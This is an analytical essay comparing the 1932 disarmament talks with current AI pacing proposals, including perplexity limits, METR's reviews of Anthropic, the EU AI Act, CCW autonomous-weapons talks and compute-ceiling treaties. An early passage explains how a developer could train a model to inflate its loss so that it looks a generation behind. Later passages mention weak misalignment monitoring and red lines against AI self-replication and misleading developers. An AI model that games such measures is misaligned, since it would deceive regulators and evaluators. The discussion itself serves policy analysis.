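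The test text is harder to standardise. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so Kaplan considers the two companies' scores impossible to compare directly. The same model would get a lower loss on repetitive code than on varied code. OpenAI has also admitted that it held back only a small amount of text for testing.

A developer could also make a model look worse on purpose. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but could still be extremely capable. A less obvious version might work in practice. Suppose a programming symbol makes up one token in 200 of the test text, and the developer trains the model to give that symbol a probability of one in a billion. Each occurrence then has a loss of about 20.7, which raises the average loss by about 0.1. A model with a real loss of 0.68 would score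 about 0.78 and appear to be a generation behind.

An independent tester who looked at the errors would soon notice a single missing symbol, but might miss many small distortions. Larsen and colleagues still consider a perplexity limit harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because the limit is at least a definite number. There is no evidence so far that any company has distorted its loss this way, and until now none had a reason to, since researchers use the score to plan their own work.

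### Whether each company's measure favours it

The commissions of 1932 gave each delegation a reason to condemn the weapons it could do without, and a company might choose a measure of AI progress in the same way. The next table shows two imaginary companies, one better at pretraining and the other at reinforcement learning.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of its best model | 0.72 | 0.80 |
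| Capability index | 160 | 170 |
| If no model may have a loss below 0.75 | Must stop | May continue |
| If no model may score above 165 | May continue | Must stop |

Self-interest would explain both choices if Company A proposed the index and Company B proposed the loss, but it would be a poor explanation if each company proposed the measure that stopped its own work.

OpenAI does not fit neatly into either case. A limit on pretraining would have suited it from 2023 to late 2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and that nearly all the company's progress came from later stages of training. But the loss has fallen sharply since GPT-5.3, and OpenAI's next internal model is further ahead again. A cap in late 2026 would therefore restrict work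 in which OpenAI was succeeding. Pachocki also acknowledged that publishing the scores showed competitors more clearly where the company stood.

OpenAI could still benefit if the first limit were far enough away for it to finish its next model. Where the limit is set would matter as much as what it measures, and the company has not proposed where to set it. OpenAI also knows of other options. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, Altman has taken employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed.

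Anthropic prefers a combination of measures, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. These measures are more directly related to the dangers that worry both companies than a loss score is, but they require more judgment. Someone has to decide, for example, how much of a discovery to credit to an AI agent when a researcher chose the problem and checked the answer. The capability index in Kaplan's argument is also Anthropic's own.

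None of this shows that Anthropic chose its measures because it would do well on them. Kaplan's main objection is correct by OpenAI's own figures, whatever his motives. Perplexity also has support outside OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, calling it "a natural metric to track".

Testing both companies' models on the same unseen text and the same set of tasks would give better evidence. If each company were further from the limit on the measure it prefers, that would support the charge of self-interest. The support would be stronger if a company changed its preference when its position changed, or if internal documents showed that it had first calculated the effect on its rivals. The published loss curves cannot settle the matter because they can only be used to compare how fast each company is improving.

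A measure based on computing power would avoid some of these problems. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean propose that companies disclose how they use their chips, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that companies then move chips from improving capabilities to safety research and serving customers. An auditor could count the chips but would still have to classify the work done on them, and some work, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, makes the model both safer and more useful.

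Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a definition that would hold even if companies redescribed their work to escape it. They preferred counting some harmless research as capabilities work to missing research that speeds up AI. This makes relabelling less useful, but researchers doing some real safety work would then have to compete for the restricted chips.

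### What outside evaluators can check

METR's work at Anthropic shows how far an outsider can currently test a company's claims. On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, which covers the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards or training.

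METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review supports outside checking, since METR reached a less favourable judgment than Anthropic did and was able to publish it. But readers have to rely on METR's account of what the missing examples showed.

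The same difficulty was greater in METR's next study, which examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which findings depended on the missing material.

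Anthropic said the removals were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would be useful to competitors. But the same right to remove information would let a company hide something embarrassing, and an outside reader could not tell which reason applied. METR added that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

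Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They would work inside the company, report incidents and check measurements such as the share of research done by AI. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among the principles that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants in legislation. OpenAI's two essays name no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief, although Pachocki suggested that developers agree on ways to check each other's safety claims.

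To enforce a perplexity limit, an evaluator would need text that no developer had seen, direct access to each model before reinforcement learning, and a score calculated per character. The evaluator would also have to confirm that the company built its finished product from the model it submitted, not a stronger one.

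## Whether a law escapes what defeated a treaty

An evaluator can make such checks only if the company consents or a law requires it. A legislature can pass that law, which is the main reason to doubt that the deadlock of 1932 has much bearing on AI. The delegates who disagreed about tanks represented sovereign governments, and nobody could overrule them. The Air Commission rejected the German motion on military aircraft by 22 votes to 7, but no government had to change anything. By contrast, the AI Act, which the European Parliament approved by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, binds every company offering AI in the EU, including those that lobbied against it.

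### Courts, inspectors and faster corrections

Courts can settle disputes over what a law's definition counts, whereas the delegations had no court to settle theirs over aircraft. EU law places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In 2023 the European Commission decided that the fashion retailer Zalando qualified, with about 83 million. Zalando argued that only about 31 million counted, because the rules concern platforms for outside sellers and it also sells its own stock. In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the Commission because Zalando could not show which users had seen only its own goods.

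Under the AI Act, the Commission can also require documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and test the model itself. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion that hid a large training run could be fined up to €300 million.

A government can correct its own rules faster than treaty partners can correct a treaty. The Washington naval treaty did not limit the number of cruisers below 10,000 tons, and the parties took eight years to close the gap. After Nvidia designed its A800 chip to fit the American export rule of October 2022, the US government changed the rule within about a year, without needing Nvidia's agreement.

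### Powers to revise the AI thresholds

The AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10²⁵ threshold, or add other benchmarks, as algorithms and chips improve. To do so, the Commission must adopt a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. As of 27 July 2026, the date of the latest consolidated text, the Commission had not used this power to change the threshold.

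That may have been a deliberate choice, but the figure now corresponds to a different level of capability. Negotiators chose the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed to match a given model falls by a factor of six each year. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023 using about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 1/216 as much.

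The Commission has changed a less important threshold more quickly. In April 2025 it suggested treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²² FLOP. Its July 2025 guidelines raised the threshold to 10²³. No disarmament conference could have changed a limit tenfold in three months. But the change also relieved smaller developers of duties, and the Commission made it after a consultation in which it heard from the industry.

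California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and recommend whether to update them, but only the legislature can change them, by passing a new bill. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. New York's amended act, which creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to publish annual reports, takes effect on the same day. It is too early to judge either state's reviews.

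### Competition for companies and dependence on their knowledge

A legislature that can impose a definition may still be reluctant to do so. In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the general-purpose models on which developers build other products, and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies that their governments hoped would compete with American developers. The act did include binding rules, but the strictest applied only from a threshold that very few models had reached. A government with a promising AI industry had much the same reason to want a high threshold as a government with many medium tanks had in 1932.

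Companies can also withhold their products. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model, which could process images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. But the AI Act applies to any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model, so a company can avoid the law only by giving up European customers. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. A company that earns $2 billion in Europe will probably pay, while a start-up that earns $5 million there may leave. The largest companies also have influence because they decide where to build offices and data centres.

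Regulators also depend on developers for information. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue about perplexity as a measure of progress because each had figures that no government had published. If officials have to ask companies which tests are meaningful, they are in a similar position to the politicians at Geneva who waited for reports from national experts.

A regulator, by contrast, can hire other experts. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel whose members must be independent of AI developers. The panel can formally alert the Commission to a model that may pose systemic risks, and the Commission can then designate the model even if it is below the compute threshold. Officials therefore rely less on a developer's own judgment, but the panel still needs access to the model or good public evidence about it.

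Domestic law can therefore avoid the deadlock of 1932, because someone can always decide where the line goes. Bargaining is harder to avoid, since the companies on either side of the line can still influence that decision.

### The working characterisation of autonomous weapons

No legislature can settle a disagreement between states. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties have spent more than ten years discussing autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without human intervention.

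From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts, chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, worked on a text. The group met formally for 30 days, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. On 4 September 2026 it agreed that a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and other technical components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes death, without a human operator intervening. The international lawyer Aurel Sari analyses this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

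The chair called the paragraph a working characterisation. Ireland's delegate had argued, in a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that it was futile to seek a watertight one before negotiations began. The delegations still argued over almost every word.

China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States wanted to keep the word "**lethal**", which was in the group's mandate. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and others thought it unnecessary, because the laws of war also protect people from injury and civilian property from damage. Varella (2025) describes both camps in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. In the last week, South Korea proposed adding "with lethal force", which Israel, Japan and Greece supported, according to United Nations transcripts. Belgium feared that this would exclude cyber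 weapons and weapons meant to injure. The final text covers only systems capable of killing, but it includes such a system even if an army uses it only to destroy objects.

Some delegations took **"identify"** to mean recognising an object that matches a description, while others seemed to take it to mean writing the description. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned that, on the second reading, a weapon would count only if it could set its own target profile, which many autonomous weapons cannot do. A drone that searches for tanks using a description supplied by an officer would then not count. The GGE on LAWS kept the word, but its draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) specified that a system still counts when a human sets the parameters for its targets.

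Some delegations wanted to classify a system by its design purpose or primary function. Ireland objected that this would create a loophole, because a government could say it had designed an autonomous gun for some other task. The group rejected the idea, and the chair put on record that a system's capabilities were what mattered, according to a United Nations transcript. Lawmakers must also choose between defining AI models by capability and defining them by function.

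### The exception for targets chosen by a human

The characterisation does not cover a system when the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. Norway's delegate gave the example of a particular convoy of enemy tanks moving down a road. Norway thought the exception no longer applies if the operator instead names three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield.

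Ireland warned that an operator's judgment becomes more outdated the longer a weapon searches. A convoy of soldiers at noon may include refugees by evening. Brazil therefore wanted the exception to also depend on the time and circumstances of the attack. Israel objected that the human had already made the important decision by choosing the target. China pointed out that armies have used victim-triggered weapons since the First World War. Nobody who lays a mine knows when it will explode, so a test based on the moment of attack could have brought many non-autonomous weapons into the definition.

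The table applies the chair's explanation to a hypothetical armed drone that can recognise vehicles and attack them.

| Order | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy any tank in the valley | Yes | The drone chooses targets within a class |
| Destroy the convoy that an officer has picked out | No | A human has determined the specific group |
| Destroy any empty truck in the valley | Yes | The drone could kill, even if this attack does not |

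The drone has the same abilities in all three cases, but an order can exclude it from the definition. The group had refused to classify weapons by purpose, yet the exception makes classification depend on their use again.

Sari thinks the capability test may also cover too much. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which suggested parts the weapon needed to work. A missile battery can fire without data from a military weather station, so those drafts would not have covered the station. Israel considered the old phrase ambiguous and potentially too broad, and the chair said the replacement meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, because modern armies link many sensors, computers and weapons, and the combination that finds and attacks a target can change from moment to moment. A sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could supply one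 with data. States could then have to carry out the legal review that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons.

### Why agreement was possible

States could accept a broad characterisation because it banned nothing. Several delegations argued in 2025 that inclusion in the definition did not mean prohibition. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe worked similarly, since a tank that met the definition counted towards a ceiling but was still legal.

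The bans in the December draft mostly covered what the laws of war already forbid, such as using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for two further rules. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or are triggered by their presence. The other would limit autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars. Other objects can stop being military targets before a weapon strikes, as when a bus that carried soldiers in the morning later carries only civilians. Earlier drafts had included the second rule, but the group removed it.

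Some governments made sure the agreed text would commit them to little. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and that human control did not mean constant direct control. It also said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Before the text was public, campaign groups were already accusing leading countries of stalling, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

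Varella, who writes for the disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will, notes that heavily militarised states and their allies supported the word "lethal". She suspects that some wanted to delay negotiations or limit them to a few weapons. As in 1932, a delegation's interests do not prove that it is arguing insincerely, and keeping a word from the group's mandate is a respectable legal position. The last-minute changes are better evidence of tactics, but Austria did not name the states responsible.

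### The review conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW then met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account of the meeting, describes how supporters kept weakening their proposal to win over the two governments.

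| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
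| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Russia reportedly refused to accept either "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions". Under the final text, the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

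In 1932 governments approved a ban in principle but could not agree on which weapons it covered. The reverse happened in 2026, when they agreed on a description of the weapons but not on negotiating a ban. Their agreement on the description may not last once a prohibition depends on it, because each word will matter more. Sari expects the unresolved questions to return in any negotiations.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate in a forum without a consensus rule, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Løvold thinks they now have to. Russia has said that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive, and a treaty would not bind Russia or the United States if they didn't join it.

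### China's five characteristics and France's 70-ton tank

China had proposed a much narrower description in 2022, in a working paper for the same talks. It distinguished acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones, and gave the unacceptable ones five basic characteristics:

- they carry enough explosive or other means to kill;
- they operate without human control throughout the task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
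- they kill regardless of conditions and targets;
- they learn from their surroundings and develop abilities beyond what humans expected.

If a weapon must have all five, hardly any real weapon qualifies. An armed drone that chose its own victims and improved with experience would still be acceptable if its operator could switch it off. Commanders would not normally want a weapon that nobody could stop, so a government could promise to give up such weapons without losing anything it planned to use.

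France's 70-ton threshold for offensive tanks had the same effect, because its heaviest tank weighed about 69 tons. Both governments supported a prohibition in principle but defined the prohibited weapon so that the ban would affect few existing forces.

The similarity does not go much further. France was known to have a tank just below its proposed weight limit, but no public evidence shows that China wrote its list around a particular weapon. An inspector could weigh a tank but could not tell from the outside whether a drone's software would obey an order to stop, and an army could change that software overnight. China also called its list open to additions and in 2026 accepted a characterisation that requires neither indiscriminate killing nor learning, whereas France never accepted the lower weight limits others proposed in the Land Commission.

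### China's draft export list

A government that acts alone can write whatever definition it likes. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover a company that deploys a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners who use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. It would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or published papers, and offer simpler licences for open-source exports.

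These exemptions depend on how a technology leaves China more than on how dangerous it is. A Chinese company might need a licence to install a model in a data centre in Malaysia, but not to let a Malaysian customer send questions to the same model in Shanghai. The customer could get equally harmful answers either way. The distinction makes more sense if the main aim is to keep control of the technology, because the customer cannot copy a model that stays on Chinese servers. The commerce ministry also said it aimed to prevent misuse, but the exemption for public technology does little to prevent it, since anyone can download an open model.

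The exemptions also suit Chinese developers, many of which publish their models and sell access abroad. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. China didn't need other countries' consent to do this, but the list will not restrain developers in those countries.

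### Compute ceilings and red lines

Some researchers have proposed treaties to restrain developers everywhere. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments would also have to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

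The size of the cluster follows from the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, sixteen chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ and would need almost five years to reach the ceiling, so a small unregistered cluster could not easily break the ban. But it could reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, so some runs that should be supervised could go unsupervised.

Better algorithms would weaken the ceiling, so the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence. That brings back the problem of dual use, because a method that halves the cost of training could help someone build a prohibited model or let a hospital train a permitted one more cheaply. Inspectors can check the ceiling by counting chips, but to enforce the research ban they would have to judge what a researcher's idea might lead to.

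Other proposals set "red lines", which prohibit particular abilities or kinds of behaviour. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists published a list in Beijing through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. They also wrote that no system should seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or consistently mislead its developers about these abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it is safe.

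| Proposal | What it would ban | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | A count of chips and their running time |
| Beijing red lines | Dangerous abilities and behaviour | Tests of each model, and agreement on what counts as serious |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Developing AI far better than humans at nearly everything | A way to recognise such a system before anyone finishes it |

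The red lines describe the danger more directly than a compute ceiling does, but they are harder to apply. OpenAI has already judged that its Astra model reached the higher of the company's two thresholds for cyber ability. A treaty banning models that can carry out serious attacks might therefore ban a model that defenders use to find and repair flaws. A treaty banning only the use of models for such attacks would avoid this, but inspectors could not enforce it until an attack had happened.

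A compute ceiling would be easier to check, but it would require larger cuts from some countries than from others. To stay under the proposed ceiling, the American company xAI would have had to shrink its training run for Grok 4 by a factor of about 500, while the Chinese company DeepSeek would have had to shrink its run for V3 by a factor of about three. A uniform ceiling would fall hardest on the country with the most chips, just as a general ban on heavy weapons would have fallen hardest on France.
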